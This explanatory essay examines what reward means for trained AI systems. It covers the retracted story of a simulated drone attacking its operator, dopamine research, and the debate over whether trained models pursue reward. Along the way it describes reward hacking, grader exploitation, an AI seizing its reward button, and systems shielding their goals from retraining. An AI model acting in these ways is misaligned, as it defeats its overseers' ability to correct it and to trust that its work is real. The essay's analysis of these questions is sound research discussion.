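A drone can't act on these sums just because they are true. The simplest way for it to learn to attack the operator is to do so by chance in a run that scores well. Suppose training runs have averaged 60 points, and the training program uses this average as its baseline. In one run, the drone happens to fire at the operator's position and then destroys all ten threats. The run earns 100, which counts as +40, so the update makes that shot more likely. Once the trainers add the penalty, a run like this earns 50 and counts as −10, so the update makes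 the shot less likely. A run in which a missile happens to hit the tower still earns 100 and counts as +40.

Repeated updates of this kind could produce the whole sequence in Hamilton's story. The drone wouldn't need to know what an operator is, understand why the vetoes stopped or care about points. But somebody would have to program the simulation so that missiles could hit the operator and the tower, and so that hitting either one ended the vetoes.

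The accident also has to happen during training. If an untrained drone would fire at the operator in one run out of every 100,000, the chance that it would do so at least once in 10,000 runs is only about one in ten. The penalty likewise has no effect on this kind of drone until it has killed the operator again and received the lower score. Hamilton described the trainers as telling the drone, "Hey don't kill the operator", but a warning would work only if the drone could understand it.

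The other way is by planning. A planner could work out the attack without having tried it, if it had a good enough model of its situation. It would have to predict that the vetoes come from the operator through the tower, that they will stop if either is destroyed, that the weapon stays unlocked when no veto arrives, and that the scoring program will keep awarding points afterwards. Cohen wanted the British government to regulate this kind of system, and listeners would naturally imagine one when Hamilton said that the drone "started realising" what its operator was doing.

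A planner could still want either points or the destruction of missile sites. The penalty would separate these two aims because it takes away points without reducing the number of sites to destroy. A planner that wanted points would switch to the tower as soon as it learned about the penalty, while one that wanted to destroy missile sites would have no reason to spare the operator unless further training changed what it wanted. The drone's switch is therefore the part of the story that most suggests a desire for points. But a drone that had learned by accident would also switch after enough training runs with the penalty. To distinguish it from a planner that wanted points, engineers would have to tell the drone about the penalty without training it further, and see whether its behaviour changed.

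The drone's behavior is specification gaming whatever its motive, because the drone never interferes with the program that counts its points. Vice compared the drone to Bostrom's paperclip maker and to a paper by a researcher affiliated with Google DeepMind, evidently the one by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. Vice presented the two as similar warnings without indicating that only the agent in the paper is after its reward.

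Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who has written several books on military AI, was one of the few commentators to question the motive attributed to the drone. He told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning agents often do surprising things, but that this rarely involves an agent "having some higher-level understanding and then turning on its controller". More often, he said, they take directions literally or find hacks in their reward system.

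Scharre's example was a program that learned to play Tetris, a game of stacking falling blocks, and paused the game before the last block fell "so that it would never lose". That wording also gives the program a purpose, though a much more modest one than the drone's. A program that tries buttons at random will soon press pause, and if losing lowers its score, training updates will favour pausing at the right moment. A plan that involves killing a particular person is much harder to find by chance, so the Tetris program is a better guide than the drone to what simple agents do.

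### How far the correction travelled

The correction came quickly and many news organisations published it, but the original story kept circulating. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found Instagram posts that shared the story after Hamilton had withdrawn it, including one that read "Literally, Skynet". Some used Vice's original headline, which Vice had already changed. Sandboxx wrote a few weeks later that people had largely ignored the correction. Shanahan thought "the damage was done", although the quick retractions had helped.

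Several articles were never fully corrected. In November 2026, more than three years after the talk, Defence Connect's report still presented the test as real, with no correction. So did a report by DroneXL in December. TweakTown included Stefanek's denial towards the end of its article but kept a headline in which a drone kills a US military official. Task & Purpose also added the correction near the end of its article but didn't change the headline, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. That headline is true in a narrow sense, since an Air Force officer did say it, but it would mislead people who read nothing else. These individual cases don't show what share of readers saw the correction.

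Even careful journalists described the drone as thinking. In a long investigation of military AI for The War Horse later in 2023, Stratton and Kehrt wrote that the drone "soon realized" its operator stood in the way of its task. They reported the Air Force's denial two paragraphs later. They also quoted Hamilton's view that the outcome was plausible, so readers learned that the killing was imaginary, but the article gave them no reason to doubt that a real drone would reason this way.

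The fact-checkers also didn't discuss whether a drone trained with points would know about the points or want them. Tuquero rated the claim that the drone had killed its operator "False", Reuters' verdict was "Missing context", and Full Fact reported that the Air Force had denied it. They were checking whether the event had happened, which was the right thing to check first, but a reader could accept all their corrections and still believe that such a drone would know about its points or want them.

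Hamilton's defence of the story encouraged that belief. He was right that designers can accidentally make a veto lower a system's score, as simple arithmetic shows. But whether a drone would find the attack depends on how it learns, what its simulation contains and how its weapon is locked. Shanahan, who had more than 35 years of military service, didn't think it could have happened as Hamilton described. He also expected the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons to catch anything of the kind. Hamilton had said there was no need to run an experiment, but one could have tested his claim that the outcome was plausible.

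## Dopamine as an explanation of reward

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells in the brain use to signal to others. Unlike a dog's treat or a drone's points, it comes from inside the learner, so people who compare reward to dopamine seem to be describing what goes on inside an AI system. Scientific American's *Dopamine* describes a popular picture in which dopamine is bliss and everyone is chasing a "hit" of it through drugs, food, sex or social media. If reward were like that, a trained system would have an obvious motive to get more of it.

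Neuroscientists have a better reason for linking dopamine to reinforcement learning. The firing of many dopamine neurons closely resembles the reward prediction error that training programs calculate. This number is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, so it is not itself a reward or a measure of pleasure.

### Prediction errors

The number is the *prediction error*, which is the reward that arrives minus the reward the learner predicted. Suppose a learner predicts 0.8. If a reward of 1 arrives, the error is +0.2. If nothing arrives, the error is −0.8. If the learner had predicted 1 and received it, the error would have been 0.

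The learner uses the error to correct its next prediction. With a learning rate of 0.5, an error of +0.2 raises the prediction from 0.8 to 0.9, and an error of −0.8 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4. If the reward comes on four trials in five, 0.8 is right on average, because four errors of +0.2 cancel one of −0.8.

Many training programs do something similar when they subtract a baseline, such as the average of earlier rewards, from the reward. That average is a crude prediction of the reward, so the difference is a crude prediction error.

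A prediction can also change before any reward arrives, such as when a light that usually precedes juice comes on. The *temporal difference* error accounts for this change. It is the current reward plus the new prediction of future reward, minus the old prediction. Most versions shrink the new prediction slightly because later rewards count for less. The Atari agent's training program used this kind of error. In the earlier example, the target was 2.98 and the network's estimate was 2.5, so the error was 0.48.

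Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference methods in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used these methods to explain activity they saw in monkeys' brains.

### Juice for monkeys, water for mice

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on, and the juice itself no longer produced a burst. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell below normal just when the juice would have come.

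The temporal difference error follows the same pattern. Here the juice is worth 1 and nothing shrinks later rewards:

| Moment | Reward now | New prediction | Old prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light comes on after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

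The third row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that dopamine is pleasure. A thirsty monkey presumably still enjoys juice it expected, yet the neurons didn't respond to that juice.

Schultz and colleagues also describe an older experiment that separates learning from enjoyment. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound, always presenting it with the light before the food. The rat eats as before but learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from.

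They therefore called the dopamine response a "teaching" signal, and noted that it carries little information. The neurons responded the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, so an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. The equivalent in a training program is a number used in the update, such as the reward minus the baseline.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard found that the dopamine signal was richer than a single number (*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, 2020). They started from an AI method in which many predictors learn from the same rewards but weigh their errors differently. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor that weighs positive and negative errors equally settles at 0.5. An "optimistic" predictor, which gives positive errors triple weight,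 settles at 0.75, because an error of +0.25 counted three times balances an error of −0.75. A "pessimistic" one, which gives negative errors triple weight, settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.5 would then produce a negative error in the optimistic predictor and a positive error in the pessimistic one.

To look for this in the brain, Dabney and colleagues analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The dopamine neurons switched from a negative to a positive response at different amounts. If they had all shared one prediction, they should have switched at about the same amount. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Both kinds turned up in the same animal.

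In a second task, three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Of 31 neurons, ten had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% odour and nine had significantly pessimistic ones. Chance would have produced about three in total. The researchers could also reconstruct the range of rewards in the first task fairly accurately from the neurons' firing rates.

"Optimistic" here describes a neuron's calculations, not the mouse's mood. The result also makes a "hit" of dopamine harder to picture, because the same drop of water makes some of a mouse's dopamine neurons fire faster and others fire more slowly.

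### Wanting without liking

Dopamine does more than teach, because an animal that loses it stops doing what it had already learned. Kent Berridge and his colleagues used a poison to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that these rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward.

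The rats still seemed to enjoy sweetness. When the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. Human babies make similar faces at sweet tastes. The rats could even learn to dislike the taste, so some learning about rewards survived the loss of dopamine. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, without any sign that they liked it better. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

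Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting" but not liking. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean an attraction that need not be conscious. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more often.

Correcting "dopamine is pleasure" to "dopamine is wanting" makes the comparison with AI riskier, because wanting is much closer to reward-seeking than pleasure is. In a brain, dopamine seems to help both to change what the animal will do in future and to move it to act now. Schultz and colleagues suggested that the signal might adjust connections between neurons and also influence choices directly.

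In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the prediction error is used only for learning. A game-playing network keeps playing without it once training ends, whereas the rats without dopamine would not even walk over to their food. An AI system may have something else that works like wanting, but the prediction error in its training is not evidence of it.

### The rat with a wire in its head

The best-known evidence that a brain can have its own reward button came from an electrode that missed its target. James Olds went to McGill University in 1953 and planned to stimulate a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. *James Olds*, a biographical memoir (Thompson, 1999), includes his account of what happened instead. He used the misplaced electrode to give a rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back. By the second day he could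 steer it almost anywhere in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction.

Olds then kept the rat without food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at both ends of the crossbar. The rat could get a shock halfway along the right arm. It went there, stopped, and never reached the food.

Olds and Peter Milner next let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The first rat pressed about once every five seconds. Later rats pressed 2,000 times an hour when the electrode was in some parts of the hypothalamus. Critics suggested that the shocks merely caused a kind of seizure, but Olds showed that rats would learn a maze to get the stimulation, much as hungry rats learn one to get food.

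The word *wireheading* comes from these experiments. People who write about AI use it for a system that takes control of its own reward signal, which is a kind of reward tampering. Cohen's dog in the treat cupboard is an everyday example.

In print, Olds was careful about what he attributed to the rats. He wrote that lever pressing translated a rat's "desire", which he put in quotation marks, into a rate that anyone could measure. He was less restrained in the laboratory, where a colleague remembered him acting out the first rat, which looked up at him as if to say "whatever it was, I want to do it again". In Robinson and Berridge's terms, 2,000 presses an hour is good evidence of "wanting", but it doesn't show how much the rat liked the stimulation, so the rats may not have been in ecstasy.

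The rats are also a poor model for the AI system in Cohen's argument, which plans to take control of its reward. Olds's rats had no such plan, since the experimenter gave the first rat its shocks and later rats had a lever within reach. A policy with two weights could learn to press a lever in the same way, after first pressing it by chance.

When Olds turned off the current, his rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. The policy, with its weights fixed after training, would keep pressing forever. An AI system that did this would look more obsessed than the rat, even though its pressing would depend less on the reward.

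### What else dopamine might teach

Since about 2010, neuroscientists have found many dopamine signals that don't fit the original account. Some researchers want to revise that account, and others want to replace it.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of prediction error in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to a left or right port, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. In one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the half of the brain being recorded. Dopamine there did not respond when a reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected.

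The signal looked like an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the mouse did and what it would usually do on hearing that sound. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. When the researchers used light to trigger extra dopamine there as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually came to repeat the choice for that sound. But the mice neither sought nor avoided places where they got the same stimulation.

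This dopamine strengthens a habit without any reward and apparently without being pleasant. It can't teach a task by itself, because a learner that only repeats its past choices never finds out which choice is better. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random. One with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster. So the finding adds to the original account without replacing it. It also shows that a brain can store a rewarded behaviour as a plain habit, which is one of the things the CoastRunners boat may have learned.

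In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animal.

Vijay Namboodiri and his colleagues made a more direct challenge in 2022, proposing that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes one of their eleven tests. If an animal keeps getting sugar without warning, the standard prediction-error model predicts that its dopamine response will shrink, while theirs predicts that it will grow. The test found that the response grew. Joe Paton, who ran the same tests on other versions of the prediction-error model, replied that these could explain most of the data. Namboodiri thought this was fair, but objected that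 the theory's defenders should not switch versions between experiments.

Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington propose instead that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. In the worked examples, dopamine would then correspond to the learning rate of 0.5, not the error. Coddington points out that well-trained animals usually still respond to a reward they expect, though less strongly, so most real recordings don't show the zero that appears in the table.

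The prediction-error account has recently gained some support. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard found a circuit of just two types of neuron that approximately computes the temporal difference error, even in mice that had not been trained to expect anything. Namboodiri said that the result didn't "totally rule out" his model, and Uchida did not claim that all reward learning works this way.

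The argument is therefore about what dopamine teaches and how. None of these proposals brings back the idea that dopamine is pleasure.

### Dopamine in public explanations of AI

*Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website about the company's mouse study, says that the brain calculates a prediction error, broadcasts it through dopamine and uses it "to drive learning". It compares the optimistic and pessimistic neurons to a choir singing in harmony, but does not suggest that an AI system enjoys anything or is trying to get dopamine.

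The researchers wrote that finding the method in the brain gave them more confidence that AI research was "on the right track". That confidence is reasonable if it means the method is a good way to learn. But the finding is not evidence that AI systems share the motives of mice, because the study compared only how the two might make predictions.

ACM announced Barto and Sutton's Turing Award in March 2025. In his article for Fast Company Middle East, Ambuj Tewari compared AI's learning to a dog getting a treat. He mentioned dopamine only near the end, where he said that researchers had used reinforcement learning algorithms to explain findings about the dopamine system. He didn't describe AI as hooked on dopamine, though the award gave journalists an obvious chance to do so. The Associated Press came closer with its phrase "hedonistic machines".

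*Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Brodsky's interview with Barto for IBM, doesn't mention dopamine. Barto said there that human reward functions come from mechanisms that "evolved over millions of years", and that different parts of the brain probably receive different signals. He also raised what he called an unusual hypothesis, that each neuron is a reinforcement learner and the brain is a society of them. If so, the neurons would receive the teaching signal, and what the whole animal wants would be a further question.

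Explicit claims that an AI system gets or craves a hit of dopamine seem rare. Comparisons to dog treats and game scores are much easier to find in published explanations of AI. The dopamine comparison probably influences readers mostly indirectly, when a writer correctly says that reinforcement learning resembles the brain's dopamine system and the reader already believes that dopamine is pleasure. That belief is hard to give up. Nora Volkow, the director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Scientific American that dopamine is "not the pleasure molecule" of media reports. But Robinson and Berridge quote a 2016 article by Volkow and colleagues, which links reduced dopamine signalling to a duller capacity for pleasure, as an example of how even leading specialists slip back into the belief.

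A writer who wants to keep the comparison could say that the training program computes something like a dopamine signal and uses it to adjust the network. "The AI gets a hit of dopamine when it is rewarded" is wrong even as an analogy, because it confuses the reward with the error. If a model receives a reward of 1 when the baseline is 1, the error is zero, which is equivalent to no dopamine response.

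### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

The comparison became more literal in February 2026, when Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou reported finding "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" inside language models (*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*). They chose the names by analogy with neuroscience. A "neuron" in their paper is one of the thousands of numbers that a layer of the network passes to the next.

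They looked for the dopamine neurons in two versions of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, that had been through reinforcement learning. The method had four steps:

1. The model wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, which the researchers split into paragraphs.
2. At each break, they had the model finish the solution several times from that point and counted how often it got the right answer. If it succeeded 30% of the time before a paragraph and 70% of the time after it, that paragraph had an error of about +0.4.
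3. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict these errors from the numbers inside the model. They used only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.
4. They removed the probe's least important inputs and checked whether it still worked.

The probe did almost as well with a small fraction of its inputs, and Xu and colleagues called those inputs dopamine neurons. One of them peaked when the model found a key step in a problem it had seemed likely to get wrong. In another problem, the same neuron dipped at the point where the model made a logical mistake.

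The researchers had three models write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. The models solved 72.3% of the problems on average this way, compared with 66.1% when the researchers picked a candidate at random.

The value neurons predict whether the model will succeed before it has written anything. Given one question that a model would get right and one that it would get wrong, a probe using these neurons ranked them correctly 67% of the time on average, only slightly better than the 62% achieved using the length of the question. When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, one model's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero hardly changed the score. The researchers call these results preliminary,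 partly because the neurons they removed may overlap with ones that simply carry very large values.

So the study measured information about whether an answer is going well, not pleasure, craving or any attempt to make the dopamine neurons more active. The model also learned nothing from these neurons during the experiment, because its weights stayed fixed. A monkey's dopamine neurons are called a "teaching signal" because they appear to play a role in learning, and the units in Qwen resemble them only in their pattern of activity.

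The finding still matters for what trained systems want because a language model that carries an estimate of its own success, unlike the policy with two weights, has at least one thing that reward-seeking requires. But a model that only wanted to get the mathematics right would need the same estimate. In these problems, an answer earned a high reward exactly when it was correct. To tell the two aims apart, researchers would have to give the model a grader that marks some wrong answer as right.

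## The dispute over whether reward is what a trained system aims at

A language model that wants correct answers and one that wants high grades behave alike as long as the grader makes no mistakes. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether training tends to produce the first kind of model, the second, or neither. Much of the argument took place in the comments under Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner had written his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and, by his own account, had still believed that trained agents try to maximise reward.

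The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. A cleaning robot that was a reward optimizer would leave trash on the floor if that brought more reward. Turner predicted that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, would not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake, though he expected capable agents to care about it a little.

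He also argued that a reward is not a statement of how good something is. Designers often give an agent points for partial progress to help it learn, not because they value that progress.

### Pizza, trash and a button

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward signal in the brain, and the signal strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person mostly becomes a little fonder of seeing friends and more inclined to walk to that shop.

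Someone else might have gone there thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". The brain would then strengthen that thought, and the person would gradually become more interested in reward itself. Turner considered this the most direct way to become a reward optimizer, but it requires a learner that already acts for the sake of reward. He replied that if critics could imagine a young robot putting trash away because that leads to reward, they could equally imagine a young robot in a blue room putting trash away because that leads to the wall being blue.

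That reply is incomplete because only some rooms have blue walls, while high reward accompanies every successful task in every room. A robot trained in enough rooms would have little use for thoughts about blue walls, but thoughts about reward could still be useful.

Turner thought the word "reward" made his opponents' view seem more plausible because it suggests pleasure in ordinary English. He proposed replacing it with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot gets better at spotting trash and picking it up, and later it learns what the button does. "Why, exactly, would the AI seize the button?" Turner asked. Pressing it would only make the robot press the button more often.

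A robot that wants clean floors would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would make the robot care only about pressing, and the floors would get dirty. Turner thought most people don't try to stimulate their own reward systems directly for the same reason. In his view, they care about other things, such as their dogs, and don't want to become people who don't.

Like Skinner's "reinforcement", the new name is useful because it doesn't imply that a robot would enjoy having its cognition updated. But renaming the button doesn't show that the robot won't want it. Cocaine also updates cognition, and some people go to great lengths to get it. In a footnote, Turner included his collaborator Quintin Pope's point that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change what the robot wants. Turner counted this as power-seeking rather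 than reward-seeking, but either could put the person holding the button at risk.

The evidence from humans is also mixed. Turner, like the hosts who interviewed Cohen, used evolution to argue that selecting for something does not guarantee a creature that pursues it. But he admitted in another footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward, those people would be choosing reward over the task. Turner didn't think pleasure and reward were the same, and the research on dopamine supports him, but the example still shows that people can care about how eating feels as well as about the food.

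### The learner that has to try everything

Textbooks contain proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the best possible policy for a given reward. These proofs seem to contradict Turner, so he asked what they assume. He wrote that if such a proof applied to people, their learning algorithm could force them to become drug addicts.

Suppose a drug brings a reward of 1,000 and is 100 steps away, and the algorithm shrinks the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay. From the starting point, the drug is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366. Staying at home and getting a reward of 1 at every step is worth only 100 in total. An algorithm called value iteration passes the drug's value back from each place to its neighbors until that value reaches the starting point. The policy then sends the learner to the drug.

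The calculation can do this only if it takes the drug into account. A learner without a complete model of its world would have to try the drug, and it is generally guaranteed to find the best policy only if it keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot that did this would soon drive off a roof. Turner concluded that the proofs do not apply, "even in spirit", to capable agents in the real world.

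This defeats the proofs, but training might still usually produce reward-seeking even if nothing guarantees it. Most successful uses of neural networks are not backed by proofs either.

### Who was making the mistake?

Several researchers replied that few of their colleagues made the error Turner was correcting. Evan Hubinger pointed to a paper he co-wrote in 2019, which explicitly said that nobody knew how to produce an agent that really optimises a specified reward. Richard Ngo accepted the essay's core claim but disagreed with most of the rest. He thought Turner had overstated both the point and how many people had missed it. He suggested distinguishing the training algorithm's target from the trained policy's, because "the agent's target" could mean either.

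Turner replied that people could give the right answer when pressed and still reason as if they didn't believe it. He said he was explaining the point to someone nearly every week, and that one senior researcher had admitted making the mistake about a particular training scenario. In a later note under the 2022 essay, he reported that Bengio, whose Senate testimony made a similar claim, had disagreed with him in person.

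A survey could show how many researchers were confused, but nobody in the exchange had one. The number also makes no difference to what trained systems want. Ngo's distinction does help with that question, because it allows someone to hold that training aims at reward but the trained policy doesn't.

### Sutton's kitchen robot

The distinction also removes part of the apparent conflict between Turner and Richard Sutton, who has called reward the modern way to formulate a goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Its example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. Maximising this simple reward would require perception to tell clean plates from dirty ones, memory to keep track of where things go, and perhaps social skill to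 persuade young children to make less mess.

Turner at first called the paper's thesis plainly wrong and was amazed that nobody in the field had objected. Ngo replied that the paper was about what reward can drive a system to do, and that this could happen without the system ever thinking about reward. Biologists likewise say evolution favours fitness without claiming that rabbits think about fitness. Turner reread the paper and found it "much less egregious", though he still believed Sutton and his co-authors had missed the main point.

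Ngo's reading fits the paper's main claim. Silver and colleagues say they are describing the problem the agent has to solve and do not "delve into the nature of the agent". They define reward as a special observation that the environment sends to the agent at every step, so their agent includes whatever part of the program learns.

Sam Ringer used a narrower boundary in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, one that included only the network being trained. He asked readers to imagine that the network is conscious. It wakes up with no memories, takes some actions, falls unconscious, and wakes up again slightly changed, without ever encountering a reward. Sutton could be describing the same computer as Ringer, but he also includes the program that trains the network.

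But the paper does not always address the problem. It describes maximising the reward signal as the kitchen robot's "singular goal", and a footnote suggests that a person might measure cleanliness by occasional inspection. In that case, a robot that wanted the reward could hide the pans in the oven just before each inspection and earn as much reward as a robot that wanted a clean kitchen and washed them every day. Defining the goal as the reward doesn't establish which robot the training would produce.

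Goals remain central for Sutton, who said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal was the essence of intelligence, and that predicting the next word did not count as a goal because it did not involve changing the world. If a system's goal is by definition whatever its reward specifies, a trained system that pursues something else is pursuing its goal badly, whereas Turner would say it is pursuing a different goal. Both descriptions fit the behavior of the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin, but Turner's makes it easier to predict where the agent will run next.

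### Biscuits, brains and the letter "e"

Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* led to similar disagreements. One commenter defended comparing reward to a dog biscuit. They argued that the biscuit goes into the dog's stomach, while a chemical signal trains its brain by rearranging the connections, which matches an update to a network's weights fairly closely. On this view, the biscuit is a better comparison than Ringer's breeding programme because the dog and the network are both single learners that change over time. But a dog also learns to go after the biscuit itself, as Skinner's warning about begging shows.

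Another reader objected that comparing reward to a dog's biscuit could explain CoinRun just as well as comparing it to breeding. Suppose a trainer asks a dog arithmetic questions and gives it a biscuit for putting its paw on the right number, but the answer is always 6. The dog will learn to put its paw on 6. Even though it wants biscuits, it has learned a rule that fails when the answer is 7. So goal misgeneralisation doesn't by itself show that a learner has no interest in reward. For CoinRun, the stronger evidence is that the agent could see no reward and kept running past the place where its own critic predicted one.

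A third exchange concerned a model whose reward is the number of times the letter "e" appears in its output. A reader thought that if the model came to aim at writing as many e's as possible, it would be a reward maximiser, because its goal and the reward function would be identical. Ringer called such a model a "letter 'e' maximiser". They worked out that by "reward function" the reader meant the mathematical rule, while Ringer meant the code that returns the number.

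As long as the code that computes the reward counts e's, the two sides disagree only about a word. If a programmer changes the code to count a's, a model that aims to write as many e's as possible will keep writing e's, while a model that aims to make the code return a high number will switch to a's as soon as it finds out. The second model could also try to edit the code. A witness who tells legislators that AI is like a dog in the treat cupboard is describing the second kind of model.

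### Systems that plan, and systems that learn to plan

The writer Gwern raised the more substantial objection that Turner's argument applies to a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems. Turner added a note in September 2023 saying his essay was about "the model-free policy gradient setting". *Model-free* methods adjust a policy without using predictions of what actions will lead to, as in the update to the policy with two weights. He agreed that programs such as AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves for ones that lead to a win, do optimise reward.

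Gwern was not satisfied with this exception, because people plan and he expected any advanced AI to plan too. He also argued that model-free training can produce a planner. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, posted in 2024, asked for proofs or experiments showing when reward becomes the target, and Gwern answered with an example.

Suppose a simple network with no input has to choose between a left arm and a right arm, and at first only the left arm gives a reward of 1. The network learns to choose left. If the designers then stop training it and move the reward to the right arm, it keeps choosing left, as the policy with two weights would.

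The designers then train a second network by the same model-free method, but this one has a memory, receives its past rewards as input and goes through many swaps during training. After the designers freeze its weights and swap the arms again, it chooses the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, then changes to the right one. Since its weights are frozen, it must be using a procedure it learned in training for detecting that the rewards have stopped and searching for them elsewhere.

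This shows that model-free training can produce a system that responds to reward as it acts. It is less clear whether the second network aims at reward. Gwern himself pointed out that designers could replace the network with one line of code that changes arms when recent rewards are too low. The code would behave in much the same way, and few people would say it has a goal. Turner's definition doesn't settle the question, because it requires a choice between the reward and the task, and here the only task is to get reward.

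The example also relies on showing the network its rewards, which developers do not usually do with language models. A coding model that changes its approach when its tests fail is responding to evidence about its reward, but the failed tests are also evidence that its program does not work.

Gwern went further and asserted that language models do optimise reward, and that this is why Claude exploits flaws in its graders. Another commenter asked for a theorem or paper to support this. Gwern's example shows that training could produce such a system, but it is not evidence that Claude's training did. A better summary of his case is his earlier statement that a model-free algorithm may learn something that optimises reward, and a planning algorithm may learn something that doesn't.

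Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, also wanted a narrower claim. He was reluctant to generalize about reinforcement learning agents because they vary so much, and would have changed Turner's "won't" to "won't necessarily". Byrnes thinks of the brain as a learner that has a model of the world, a built-in reward function covering things like hunger and friendship, and a learned sense of which plans are appealing. The plans that appeal to this learner need not be the ones that would bring the most reward, although its planning might seem to place it under Turner's exception and so support Gwern's view.

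Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he avoids because he can predict that it would be rewarding and that taking it would change what he wants. An AI system of the same type might have learned from its first few successes to like finishing tasks, reward, or both, and he thought it was hard to predict which. If it mostly liked finishing tasks and understood its own training, it could avoid situations where it would get reward without finishing the task, and so never learn to prefer reward.

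A system that can protect its goals from further training can also protect bad goals. Byrnes was "very unhappy" at the thought of AI systems protecting their goals before their designers had got them right.

### Would training find it?

People would still disagree about what training is likely to produce even if they agreed on the words and on which systems they were discussing. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, made a careful case for expecting reward-seeking. He argued that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, and that once a system understands the world well, it will usually earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. He therefore expected training to favour reward-seeking over time.

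Suppose a coding model trains on 100 problems, and on three of them the grader gives 0 to a correct program and 1 to a particular incorrect one. A model that aims at correct programs averages 0.97, while one that successfully aims at the grade averages 1. If training subtracts a baseline of 0.97 from each grade, a correct program for one of those three problems counts as −0.97 and becomes less likely, while the incorrect program counts as +0.03 and becomes more likely.

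Turner replied that training can only strengthen what a system actually does. If the model never writes the incorrect program, the training program never scores it.

In his opening comment, Christiano had also drawn a comparison to GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 did not represent the meanings of words at the start of its training, but it learned to from training on text. If training can create that ability from nothing, it is hard to see why it couldn't also create an interest in reward. Turner answered that an update mostly works through whatever the network is representing when it acts. A network that solves mazes has to represent walls and exits, but it does not have to represent a number stored in another computer. Christiano's point still led him to revise the essay in November 2022. He had originally written that reward strengthens the computations that came before it,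 and that agents which don't think about reward beforehand will not become reward optimizers. He now wrote that the first statement was "not true in general", and replaced the second with the milder claim that the most direct route to becoming a reward optimizer runs through agents that already act for the sake of reward.

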